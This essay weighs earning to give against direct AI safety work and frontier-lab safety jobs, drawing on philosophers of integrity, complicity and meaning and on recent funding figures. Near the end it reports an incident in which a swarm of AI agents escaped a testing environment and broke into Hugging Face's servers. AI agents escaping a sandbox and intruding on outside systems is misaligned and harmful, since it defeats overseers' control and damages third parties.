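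Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer, has moved between earning money to donate and working on problems directly. While he worked at Google, he and his wife, Julia Wise, gave away as much as half of their income. 80,000 Hours illustrates his situation at the time with a salary of $250,000 and donations of $125,000, enough to pay almost two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. Kaufman first left Google for Wave, a company working on mobile money for poor countries. In *Leaving Google, Joining Wave* he estimated, very roughly, that the new job was worth more than twice his donations even with a 50% chance of failure. He later returned to Google to earn money for donations, then left again in 2022 to help build an early-warning system for engineered pandemics.

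Kaufman's total donations are now much smaller, but in *Donating 80% while it still counts* (2026) he writes that the change was well worth it, because many projects mainly need dedicated people to make them happen. He still thinks money is useful, and in 2025 he and Wise drew on their savings to give 81%.

80,000 Hours no longer thinks earning to give is typically the best way to have an impact, but recommends considering it in several situations, such as when someone already earns well, is doing well in their job and does not want to change careers. It also uses earning to give as a baseline. People can first work out how much good their donations could do, then look for a job that would do more.

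### Money and people in late 2026

AI safety funding has grown since 2017, when donors gave about $9 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. The engineer's $150,000 would be about 0.4% of that grant.

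Muehlhauser argues that people are now scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving regularly ends its hiring rounds with fewer grantmakers than it planned for, and in May 2026 it extended a deadline because too few people had applied. When a strong candidate turns down an offer, he writes, the post often stays empty, and the millions that person would have directed usually go unspent for another year. Coefficient has also identified dozens of projects that nobody is running, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies. It closed one of its open calls for proposals to free staff time to look for founders, and it is now advertising for them under the name Project Tailwind. One of the speakers in *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* likewise says that when money is plentiful, organisations and projects become scarce.

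Much of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. Muehlhauser was recruiting when he wrote, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, whose reviewer used to work at Coefficient. Still, a funder that leaves money unspent gives up what the money could have achieved, and 80,000 Hours heard the same complaint from other major funders.

A commenter named Scott, who sometimes makes grants for a smaller funder, told Muehlhauser that he could name five good organisations able to use an extra $10 million. If they still lacked money, he did not see how the shortage could be of people. He also complained that organisations plead for staff and then reject thousands of very smart applicants. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient often hires generalists straight from university, though another commenter pointed out that his examples had all gone to Harvard or Oxford.

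Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want other funders so that it doesn't depend on Coefficient. Coefficient may have funded it recently and lack the time to look at it again, or may think that more funding would do some good but not enough to meet its standard. An individual donor can help in these cases, except where Coefficient has rightly judged the extra spending to be poor value. A donor who knows one organisation well can give it $150,000 without waiting for a grantmaker. Political donations are another option, and Kaufman and Wise have lately given them priority. US law caps what any one person can give directly to a federal candidate, so a billionaire cannot simply give the engineer's share as well.

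Staff at Anthropic may soon donate far more money. When the company went public in November 2026, about half of its employees were taking part in a share-donation scheme. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that participants have pledged about $23 billion, which the company would match with roughly $53 billion more. The company has about 5,300 employees, so the pledges average almost $9 million per participant. The engineer, giving $150,000 a year, would take nearly 60 years to donate that much. If even 1% of the pledges and matching shares went to AI safety, the field would gain about $760 million.

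Little of this money has reached charities yet. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that nobody knows which causes they will choose. Global health and animal welfare groups hope for a share. Some of the money may then spend years in donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving with no minimum yearly payout. The seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. But Canelakes notes that the company's filing describes these promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

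All of these sums depend on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10% from Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that some of the field's established funders are heavily exposed to AI too, so a crash could hit old and new donors together. The engineer's savings might then be unusually useful, but the engineer's job could also be at risk. Another commenter suggested that money would matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

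People look scarcer than money in the field as a whole, and the gap will probably widen once Anthropic's staff can donate. But the field is mainly short of founders, grantmakers and experienced specialists. A nonprofit may not struggle to replace an ordinary software engineer, and the rejected applicants Scott describes suggest that this is true for some posts. An engineer who could start an organisation, or fill a post that would otherwise stay empty, should probably leave industry. But an engineer who would narrowly beat a strong second candidate may do more good by staying and donating half their salary.

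In the second case it is better to give soon. Kaufman argues that money given now can help set up organisations that can later spend the larger sums well, and that the next few years are critical for AI in any case.

Safety researchers at frontier AI companies may be able to do direct work and give substantial sums at the same time, which complicates the comparison between direct work and donating. Anthropic matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, one for one for newer employees and three for one for longer-serving employees.

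### Burnout, failure and drift in values

A plan to earn and give for years can go wrong. People who take a job they hate for the money may become too miserable to stay, especially if the work feels like a betrayal of their principles. MacAskill suggests that they join a community of like-minded people or spend holidays visiting the projects they fund. Others may never get a high-paying job, because competition is fierce and some employers may want people more ruthless than altruists are. MacAskill replies that a demand for ruthlessness might rule out finance or corporate law, but hardly medicine or flying aircraft. Neither problem is pressing for the engineer, who already has the job and the salary.

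Drift in values is a more serious risk. A donor who spends every day among wealthy colleagues may gradually adopt their outlook and keep the money. MacAskill recommends announcing the plan widely, so that abandoning it would be embarrassing, or even signing a legally binding deed to give. 80,000 Hours also suggests spending time with other donors and choosing a workplace where giving does not seem strange. The organisation was very worried about drift when it started, but says it has seen many people keep to their plans over the past ten years. This is an impression rather than a measured rate, and it may be too favourable because people who stop giving probably also lose touch with 80,000 Hours.

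The break-even calculation can include drift as a loss of expected donations. Suppose the engineer plans to give for six years, until the end of 2032, and after each year there is a 10% chance of stopping for good. The expected total is then about 4.7 years' worth of gifts, a loss of 22%. The 10% is invented. People in direct work also become discouraged and leave, so only the difference between the two dropout rates should count against earning to give.

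Pursuing a very large fortune can also tempt people to do wrong. Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours once featured him as an example. He is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. 80,000 Hours concludes that people who try to become extremely rich need trusted advisers and formal checks on their power. It does not think the temptation is a big concern for people in regular jobs such as engineering.

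MacAskill accepts that all these risks reduce the donations one should expect, but denies that they make charity work the better choice in principle, because he thinks they reflect some people's weakness of will. Someone choosing by expected impact has to count a likely failure of will like any other likely failure, so the distinction matters little to them.

His more practical suggestion is to try earning and giving for a year or two and see how it goes, because moving from a lucrative career to a charity is fairly easy. In AI safety, however, the delay may matter more than he supposed. If AGI arrives at the start of 2030, waiting a year would cut the engineer's 1.3 average researcher-years to 0.6. The engineer already gives a tenth of the salary, which is a version of this trial. Raising the gift to half for a few months would test the plan with little loss, and the engineer could apply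 to the nonprofit in the meantime.

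## Refusing work one thinks wrong

The engineer's fourth option, a safety job at a frontier AI company, might rank first on every estimate so far. It pays enough to allow large donations, and the work may lower the risk. Some people would still turn it down, even if somebody worse would take the job, because they think it is wrong at present to build the models these companies build and they don't want to take part.

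Most people reason this way in extreme cases. If a concentration camp guard pointed out that someone else would have done the same work, few would excuse him, even if he was right. Large wrongs need many people, and any one of them is often easy to replace. If being replaceable cleared a person of blame, everyone involved could be innocent of a wrong they committed together.

### George and the weapons laboratory

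The best-known argument for refusing comes from Bernard Williams. His half of the debate in *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973) introduces George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His poor health limits the jobs he could do. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George opposes this research, though his wife sees nothing particularly wrong with it. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the job would otherwise go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more zeal. That is partly why he wants George to take it.

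Williams argues that a utilitarian has to find this an easy case. George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this answer is wrong and traces it to what he calls negative responsibility. If only the resulting state of the world matters, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself. If George refused the job, the rival's research would count against him just as if he had carried it out. Williams holds instead that each person is specially responsible for what they do. He bases this on the difference between George's projects and somebody else's, not on the difference between acting and standing by, which he considers too unclear to settle hard cases.

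Williams calls some projects commitments. A person may build a life around a cause, such as abolishing chemical weapons. Utilitarians can welcome this, since committed people may well be happier, but they must ask George to drop his commitment whenever keeping it would lower total utility. In his case it would, largely because another chemist is keen on weapons research. George's convictions count as one set of satisfactions among many, and a stranger's aims determine what he must do. Williams calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

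Williams thinks an adviser who counts George's guilt and misery as a drawback of the job misses the point. If taking the job is right, his guilt is mistaken, and a strict utilitarian should give it no weight, just as they should give none to the discomfort that bigots feel at the sight of a minority. George's distress expresses his belief that the work is wrong, and anyone who treats it as merely an unpleasant sensation, like a headache, has already set that belief aside. Career advisers make the same error if they treat a moral objection to an employer as a matter of personal fit.

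Williams does not say that one should always put integrity first. In his second example, Jim, a visitor to a South American town, comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to release the other nineteen if Jim kills one, and the villagers beg him to accept. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but objects to treating the answer as obvious. He also admits that thoughts about integrity alone do not settle such dilemmas. To explain why Jim's case differs from George's, he asks how much of the objection to killing people is an objection to their deaths, and whether it matters that the people at risk are present.

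The engineer's case resembles both George's and Jim's. Like George, the engineer would work for the employer for years, and the victims are hypothetical and mostly in the future. But the number of lives at stake could be far greater than in Jim's case. The engineer would also be working on safety, whereas George would have worked on the weapons themselves. Williams doesn't say how high the stakes must be before someone should give up a commitment. Peter Railton has since argued that a consequentialist can have good reason to keep deep commitments.

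### Sharing in a wrong without making it larger

Integrity depends on the commitments a person has. A chemist who never minded chemical weapons could take George's job without losing integrity, but many people would still think the choice wrong. They may be objecting to complicity, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that others commit.

Kutz argues in *Complicitous Accountability* (2010, in a book first published in 2000) that intentional participation is enough to make a person accountable for what a group does. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which he considers inhumane and without military value. About 8,000 airmen took part, so many that no ordinary crewman noticeably changed the outcome. Kutz still holds each of them accountable for the firestorm, though not as guilty as a man who killed everyone alone. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*,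 a short commentary, a crewman owes responses such as regret, memory and self-scrutiny, and perhaps active support for peace with Germany. Something would be morally wrong with an airman who said he did not care because his own plane had made no difference.

Kutz bases this on how people act together. If one person brings wine to a picnic and another brings cheese, each acts for the sake of the picnic, and each can say "we did it". *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (Pauer-Studer, 2018) describes how Kutz extends the idea to employees. An engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. By continuing to work with the company, the engineer takes part in making the mines. In another example, Miriam, who leans towards pacifism, does university research that the US Defense Department funds and will probably use for weapons.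 She says she only works in the lab. Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, and that she would not need this defense unless she already felt implicated.

Pauer-Studer thinks this relies too much on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so well that they feel no tension. She would ask instead whether a person's description of their job is coherent, given the rules and aims of the organisation that defines it. This is a useful test for someone at a frontier company who says "I only work on safety". If the safety team can delay or stop a release, the description makes sense. If the team's main task is to make models acceptable to customers, the description is closer to "I only work in the lab".

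In *On complicity and compromise*, Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin (2017) define complicity as a secondary contribution to somebody else's wrong that at least potentially helps to cause it, so taking part is not enough. A replaceable person can still make such a contribution. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of their 2013 book, gives the example of a back-up assassin who turns out to be unnecessary because the first assassin succeeds, but who would have been essential if the first had missed. By the same reasoning, George's work would be potentially essential, since the keen rival might fall ill or change his mind.

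The summary expresses the blame as a formula:

blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose).

Responsibility depends on whether people act voluntarily and know what they are contributing to. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has no responsibility, and so no blame. An engineer who knowingly joined a frontier company would have plenty of responsibility, even if they rejected its purpose, and their blame would depend mainly on how much their work helped the company do wrong. The formula works better as a checklist than as a calculation, because it adds as much blame for sharing the purpose of a petty theft as for sharing the purpose of a massacre.

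A person can be complicit only if someone else is doing wrong. If a frontier company is justified in building its models, perhaps because less careful rivals would otherwise lead, its staff have nothing to be complicit in. Someone who thinks the company is imposing an unacceptable risk on billions of people without their consent has to take the charge of complicity seriously. Even then, complicity can be the better choice. Lepora and Goodin consider aid workers who must supply a warlord to feed the starving. They argue that supplying him may be the lesser evil, but that it is more honest to call it an evil than to plead good intentions.

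### Does it help if nobody is worse off?

MacAskill thinks objections like these apply less often than people suppose. He first defends earning to give in unobjectionable jobs, then argues for what he calls the Strong Claim, that it is often ethically better to donate from a higher-paid but morally controversial job than from a lower-paid innocuous one. His examples of controversial jobs include work for petrochemical and arms companies and some kinds of financial trading. He does not defend "reprehensible" careers, such as drug dealing or contract killing.

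MacAskill imagines that Sophie, his graduate with two job offers, becomes a petrochemical engineer and gives away much of her salary. If she refused, somebody else would do the job and probably cause at least as much carbon dioxide pollution. That pollution harms everyone slightly whoever does the job, so Sophie makes nobody worse off by taking it, and her donations make some people better off. The world's poorest people, if they understood all this, would ask her to take it. MacAskill compares her to Jim because the villager Jim shoots would have died anyway.

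An AI catastrophe, like climate change, would affect everyone. If the engineer's work at a frontier company did not make catastrophe more likely, it would not put anyone at greater risk. But the engineer cannot assume, as Sophie does, that a replacement would do as much harm. A skilled engineer may speed up the company's model development more than the next applicant would, and the company might not have hired anyone else.

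On Hazem's figures, the engineer would do as much work before 2033 as an average researcher does in 3.6 years. A field of 1,100 average researchers does that much in 3.6 ÷ 1,100 of a year, or about 29 hours. By this rough calculation, an engineer who brought AGI forward by more than 29 hours would take more research time from the field than they contributed.

One employee probably has a smaller effect than that. If AGI would arrive a year later without Anthropic, and the company's 5,300 employees all contribute equally, each brings it forward by less than two hours. The one-year figure is invented, but the result suggests that a safety researcher who occasionally helps with ordinary products still does more good than harm. Contributing a single important technique could reverse that balance. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers,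 began partly as safety research, and critics say it greatly sped up the race to build more capable models. The calculation also leaves out other harms of haste, such as less time to pass laws.

### Harm that nobody intends

Some controversial jobs make particular people worse off. A trader who speculates in wheat, for example, may harm different poor people from those a replacement would have harmed. MacAskill replies that the trader foresees this harm but does not intend it. If she does less damage than her replacement would have done, she resembles someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does more, she is closer to a pilot who bombs a munitions factory to end a war early, knowing that some civilians will die. MacAskill thinks such an act can be right when the benefit is much larger than the harm, but not when it kills 100 civilians to save 101.

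Hardly anyone at a frontier company intends a catastrophe, including the people whose job is to make models more powerful. The appeal to intention therefore gives the engineer no reason to prefer a safety job to any other job there. MacAskill's requirement that the benefit be much larger is more useful. The engineer should expect to remove considerably more risk than they add, because a small net reduction in risk would not justify exposing other people to danger, and the estimate might easily be wrong by that much.

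### Schindler and Engels

MacAskill supports the Strong Claim with two historical cases. One is Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis and used the profits to buy the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill thinks Schindler would have been right to do this even if he could have escaped and saved a much smaller number. Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to work for an immoral organisation has to explain why almost everyone admires Schindler.

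Schindler deliberately ran his factories badly, whereas safety researchers at a frontier company usually help their employer, because customers and governments accept a model more readily if it seems safe. The closest these researchers come to Schindler's inefficiency is openly delaying a release because of their test results. Schindler could also count the people he saved, while they can only hope to have changed a probability. His example shows that a general ban on such jobs would be wrong, but it is weak evidence for taking any particular one.

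Friedrich Engels, a committed communist, worked for his family's capitalist firm, hated the job, and used the money to support Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed greater integrity than refusing the job would have, because Engels made a real sacrifice for his deepest commitment. The nearest equivalent today is someone who takes a job at a frontier AI company and gives the salary to groups that want to restrain the company. Someone who gives to the kind of safety research they already do is less like Engels, since a mistake about which research helps would undermine both their work and their donations.

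Engels also illustrates MacAskill's reply to Williams, which is that some people, particularly the young, have no commitment against the job in question, and others have one that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may hate the idea of working for an oil company because people who do so generally harm the climate. MacAskill argues that if she could do more for the climate by taking the job and donating, integrity requires her to revise her commitment.

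Whether this applies to the engineer depends on the objection. "These companies raise the risk" is an objection about results, so good evidence that the job would lower the risk answers it. That evidence does not answer "I will not help to impose this risk on people who never agreed to it", which is an agent-relative objection, about what the engineer would be taking part in. MacAskill grants, for the sake of argument, that George is right to refuse. Yet George could slow the development of chemical weapons by accepting, so if he objects to the weapons' effects, he too is making the campaigner's mistake. MacAskill can agree with Williams about George only if some commitments are about more than results.

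### Joe Carlsmith joins Anthropic

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, where he had spent almost seven years, mostly studying the risks of AI. He joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and the document that describes how Claude should behave. He also published a long account of the arguments against his decision.

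Carlsmith puts the probability that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits. He believes that Anthropic has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there should face that fact. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on every living person. He also thinks that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that its medical and economic benefits do not currently justify the danger. In his view, the only good reason for a company to try is that somebody else would otherwise do it. He would like governments to stop everyone from building it until people understand much better how to do so safely.

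He still thinks the job may be the best way for him to help. The work suits his background, and he expects to learn how the companies really operate. He mentions a strong objection to the work's importance, that the worst dangers may come from AI systems that ignore their instructions, and better instructions would not help much with those. He is not certain the choice is right, mainly because he might do more good elsewhere.

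He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. A leading company can test its models for dangerous behaviour, publish the results and support regulation, and he expects these benefits to outweigh Anthropic's part in speeding up the race. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he points out that a fair comparison would also have to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which for some might be valuable safety research at nonprofits.

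Even if the company did more harm than good, Carlsmith would not consider that decisive, since his own work there could still do good. In a footnote he explains that a new employee normally strengthens whatever an organisation is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but an unusual role can be an exception. A job with good results might still be wrong on deontological grounds, because it breaks a moral rule that does not depend on results. He adds that a person's choice may be correlated with other people's. On some theories of rational choice, people who reason alike should choose as though choosing for all of them, or follow the policy they would have picked before knowing their own situation.

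Suppose 500 safety researchers each conclude that a company will build dangerous models whether or not they work there, and that by working there they can make the models slightly safer. Each may be right, but if all 500 refused, the company might lose so much expertise and credibility that it had to slow down. A researcher whose reasoning is the same as everyone else's should consider what would happen if they all refused, as well as if only one did.

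Carlsmith does not work through this problem and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some safety researchers he knows, including Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez at Anthropic, are right to work where they do. If the intuition is reliable, the harm a company does is not enough by itself to rule out a job there. But people who think such jobs are wrong will hardly trust an intuition about people who already have them. In another footnote he argues that Anthropic need not stop on its own, because some rival developers would continue whatever it did, so their choices are not correlated with its own. This reply is weaker for an individual's choice, because safety researchers read the same arguments and often know one another, so their decisions are probably much more correlated than those of rival companies.

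### Equity, endorsement and rationalisation

Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on money. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and one reader thought that anyone who might have to judge a model unsafe should not stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly because of what he could donate and partly for his own freedom and his family. He said he would reconsider as he learned more about the job.

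Another Anthropic employee thought that his shares had a tiny effect on his judgment compared with his friendships at work and his secure, high-status job. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. If the employee is right, giving up the shares would solve only a small part of the problem. Donating them would not remove their influence, since someone who wants to give away a lot of money still wants the company to prosper. One person suggested the more drastic remedy of giving everything above about $100,000 a year to a charity one does not care about.

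Carlsmith also worried that joining Anthropic would look like an endorsement and make people trust the company too much. Publishing his criticisms helps those who read them, but many more people will learn only that a well-known writer on AI risk now works there. He agreed to get the company's approval for writing about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If he lost that freedom in practice, he would consider it a strong reason to leave.

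Rationalisation is harder to guard against, because values can drift among colleagues who believe in the company as well as among wealthy ones. Carlsmith had already published his main views, so any later change will be visible, and he planned to stay in touch with people who disagree. He did not promise to keep the same views, because the company's staff might be right about some things. He said he would admit it and leave if he came to think the job was a mistake.

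### What people do when someone else would do it anyway

Carlsmith notices that people who simply want to be part of the action can also use the argument that "others will build it anyway". Experiments suggest that such thoughts change behaviour. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), the economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech let people choose between receiving money and saving a mouse. People either decided alone about one mouse or decided simultaneously in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if anyone took the money. Significantly more people chose the money in the groups.

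The arithmetic partly explains this. One more refusal saves the eight mice only if all seven other members also refuse. If each has a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of that is 1 in 128, so the extra refusal saves 8 ÷ 128, or a sixteenth of a mouse, in expectation. A person deciding alone saves one mouse by refusing. Someone who cares only about results could therefore reasonably save the mouse when alone and take the money in a group. On Kutz's view, a group member who takes the money still shares responsibility for the deaths. The researchers found that people's beliefs about whether their choice would matter were a main cause of the difference between individuals and groups. They found the same pattern in a second experiment that involved charity instead of mice, and it grew stronger when people repeated the task.

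Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir tested the excuse that someone else would do it anyway more directly in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, published in 2023. Their subjects could take a selfish action, and in some conditions another subject could take it if they declined. Having a possible replacement made people more willing to take the action only when no social norm already classed it as immoral.

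Safety jobs at frontier companies seem closer to the second case, because people who worry about AI disagree about whether the jobs are wrong. An engineer considering one will therefore probably find the excuse more persuasive than they should. But the experiments involved brief choices for modest sums, and they cannot show whether the excuse is true of a particular job.

### The dispute over safety jobs at frontier companies

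Supporters of these jobs say that somebody has to apply safety research to the models that companies release. Employees can also work with unreleased models and more computing power than most nonprofits can afford. If everyone who worries about catastrophe left, the remaining staff would probably be less cautious and disclose fewer problems.

Opponents reply that the companies decide how to use the research. Methods that make a model easier to control often make it more useful, and a reassuring test result can help justify building a larger one. Confidentiality agreements may prevent a researcher from taking an important discovery elsewhere. A newcomer has little chance of changing what the company does, or even of warning others, because the most sensitive information may reach only senior staff and a whistleblower can usually speak out only once.

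80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects older opinions on the related question of whether people worried about AI should take jobs that make it more capable. The organisation asked 22 experts, and the 11 who answered disagreed widely. One thought it unacceptable by any moral standard to publish advances in capabilities. Another argued that companies already have such strong incentives that a few extra people would hardly speed them up. Several warned about how such a job might affect the person who takes it. One expert would not be surprised if someone joined a company to learn, made friends there and came to think the risks were overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. This expert favoured taking such jobs to build skills only if people kept friends who worry about AI and kept reading about the risks.

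Events at OpenAI provide evidence for both sides. The safety researcher Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders about priorities for some time, and accused it of neglecting safety for "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). That August, another former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He also said that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

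In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

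Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate an incident, disclosed in July, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

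OpenAI did not explain what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is closer to the truth. Before they lost their jobs, at least two of them were doing work that would have been hard to do from outside, and they could do it only as long as the company trusted them. An estimate of such a job's value should therefore account for the chance that it ends early, which is highest when safety and the company's interests conflict.

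A safety researcher at OpenAI has proposed that people in these jobs pledge to refuse capabilities work, take on a project only if they think its overall effect is good, and regularly discuss their work with people outside the frontier companies. Critics point out that the pledge gives people another reason to persuade themselves that their work is harmless. Talking to outsiders partly guards against this, especially if the engineer tells them before starting what would be a reason to resign. The engineer should also avoid becoming dependent on the salary, because that would make leaving much harder.

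The engineer gives up less by refusing than George did, because the engineer could work on the same problem at the nonprofit. Williams admits that his example leaves out alternatives George might have had. If the frontier job would do 1.2 times as much good as the nonprofit job, choosing the nonprofit gives up a sixth of that good, and even a modest objection might justify the loss. If the frontier job would do ten times as much good, the engineer's position is much closer to Jim's.

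## Contributing in person and choosing one's own life

Suppose the engineer has turned down the frontier company, and that donating half their industry salary would fund exactly as much safety research as they would add by joining the nonprofit. Either choice would then reduce the risk equally. Many people would still rather do the research than pay for it, which is a reason to move to direct work. Some would add that the engineer is entitled to choose even when the results are unequal, and that freedom can also protect a decision to stay in industry.

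### A move from Google to AI safety

Jen describes such a move in *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler*. She left a product operations job at Google and became a community organiser for Effective Altruism San Francisco, with funding from Coefficient Giving. She wrote the post after layoffs at Meta, to persuade people who had lost their jobs to consider AI safety.

Most of her reasons concern results. She contrasts the trillions of dollars going into AI development with the $50 million and roughly 1,000 people devoted to making it safe. She also expects AI to drastically change society within a few years, including how people work and think. A commenter replied that the $50 million figure was out of date, because Coefficient's technical AI safety team alone gave $140 million in 2025 and total funding may exceed $1 billion. This matters for the argument from neglect because, if returns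 fall as Hazem assumed, a field with twenty times the resources gets a twentieth as much from each extra dollar.

Some of what Jen writes is harder to classify. She mentions the world "your children will live in", which is an agent-relative reason. She also offers readers a job aimed at something "mission critical", which could mean that the job has large effects or that it is good to spend one's days on something important. Her appeal to readers is limited evidence of what moved her, but the two meanings can be separated by imagining she learned that another organiser would have recruited all the same people. Her reasons about neglect would then no longer support the move, and any reason she still had to be glad she made it would be a non-outcome value.

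### Doing the work and having it done

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument that people want more from life than good experiences. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines a machine that can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great novel, while they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing it is all real. Nozick thinks we would have good reason not to plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things and not just have the experience of doing them. In the machine, the engineer could experience a successful career in AI safety but would do nothing to reduce the risks from AI.

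A donor does make people safer, so the experience machine gives the engineer no reason to prefer research to donating. Nozick's "result machine", which produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced, is more relevant. Someone who cared only about making a difference could leave everything to it, but Nozick finds such machines disturbing because they would live our lives for us. Donating is much less passive, since the donor earns the money and chooses where to give it. But if the engineer's ambition is to understand dangerous AI systems, donating would leave that work to others.

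Intuitions about these machines are not entirely reliable. In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had always lived in an experience machine and could now leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, nearly half chose to stay. People may therefore be reluctant to plug in partly because they dislike change, and the same dislike could make the engineer overvalue their present job.

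Gwen Bradford's work on achievement helps clarify what doing something oneself involves. According to Dietz (2023), in *Too Easy, Too Good, Too Late?*, Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in some product, outcome or goal. The goal need not be valuable, so climbing Everest and carrying out a clever heist both count. Achievement on its own therefore gives the engineer no reason to choose AI safety over mountaineering, or over a hard technical problem at the technology company. But it does help distinguish research from donating. Transferring $150,000 takes a few minutes. Earning the money and parting with it may be very difficult, but the donor need not understand the research, and most of the competence that produces it is the researchers'.

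In some theories of meaning in life, the value of a person's goal matters. Aaron Smuts proposed in 2013 that bringing about good states of affairs is what makes a life meaningful. Susan Wolf, in a 2010 book, also required that the person find the activity satisfying. An engineer who is bored at work but pays for excellent research has a meaningful life on Smuts's view but lacks something on Wolf's. If the results are equal and the engineer would love the research, Wolf's view favours doing it in person. It would favour remaining a donor for someone who finds research dreary but takes satisfaction in giving.

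The economist Amartya Sen offers a reason that does not depend on satisfaction. He distinguishes a person's well-being from their agency, which is their pursuit of goals they have reason to value, whether or not they benefit. A campaigner who ruins their health to win their country's independence may succeed as an agent while becoming worse off. In *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), Sen also distinguishes a goal coming about from a person bringing it about through their own efforts. The engineer may want AI to go well, which could happen without them, but may also want to help make it go well, which requires their own work. They can want to help without expecting it to make them happier. Career formulas tend to leave out this reason because they count personal considerations only as fit or working conditions.

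### Dietz on making a contribution

Dietz argues that achievements matter especially to how well a person's life goes when they leave the world better than it would otherwise have been. He calls these achievements contributions. He thinks a scientist whose efforts lead to a cure for a rare disease has a better life than if she had spent her days watching television, failed to find the cure or devoted herself to questions of no scientific interest. But an uncle who helps with his nephew's homework contributes nothing, in this sense, if the boy would have worked it out just as quickly alone.

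Dietz tests the idea with the case of an entrepreneur whose yogurt brand becomes very popular. If she had never started it, people would have eaten some other yogurt and been no worse off. One night she wakes up and wonders what her success amounts to, and Dietz considers her doubts perfectly sensible. He grants that building the brand was an achievement that counts in favor of her life, but thinks her life would have been significantly better if the yogurt had improved other people's lives. An engineer at a technology company could have the same doubts about a photo-sharing feature.

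One might object that she is worse off only because she happens to care about making a difference. Dietz answers that many people care about this and could not easily stop. He also argues that her doubts would make sense even if she had previously wanted only a successful career. This second answer relies on intuition and on his assumption that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Someone who thinks well-being consists of pleasure, or of getting what one wants, will probably reject it, but could still agree that contributions make a life more meaningful.

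### Sisyphus and Heracles

In Greek myth, Sisyphus must push a boulder uphill forever, because it always rolls back down. In Dietz's version, the gods relent. The next time the boulder reaches the summit, it will stay there, and they will use it to build a marvellous temple. They also send Heracles, who could easily push it up himself. The boulder will now reach the top whether or not Sisyphus pushes it, and his pushing would not even spare Heracles any trouble, though Sisyphus may think that his work will finally accomplish something.

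Replaceability can therefore reduce the personal value of a job as well as its impact. If the nonprofit's next-best applicant would do 90% of what the engineer would do, only the remaining 10% makes the difference that Dietz requires. On his account, the wish to contribute is not a reason independent of impact, because both depend on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

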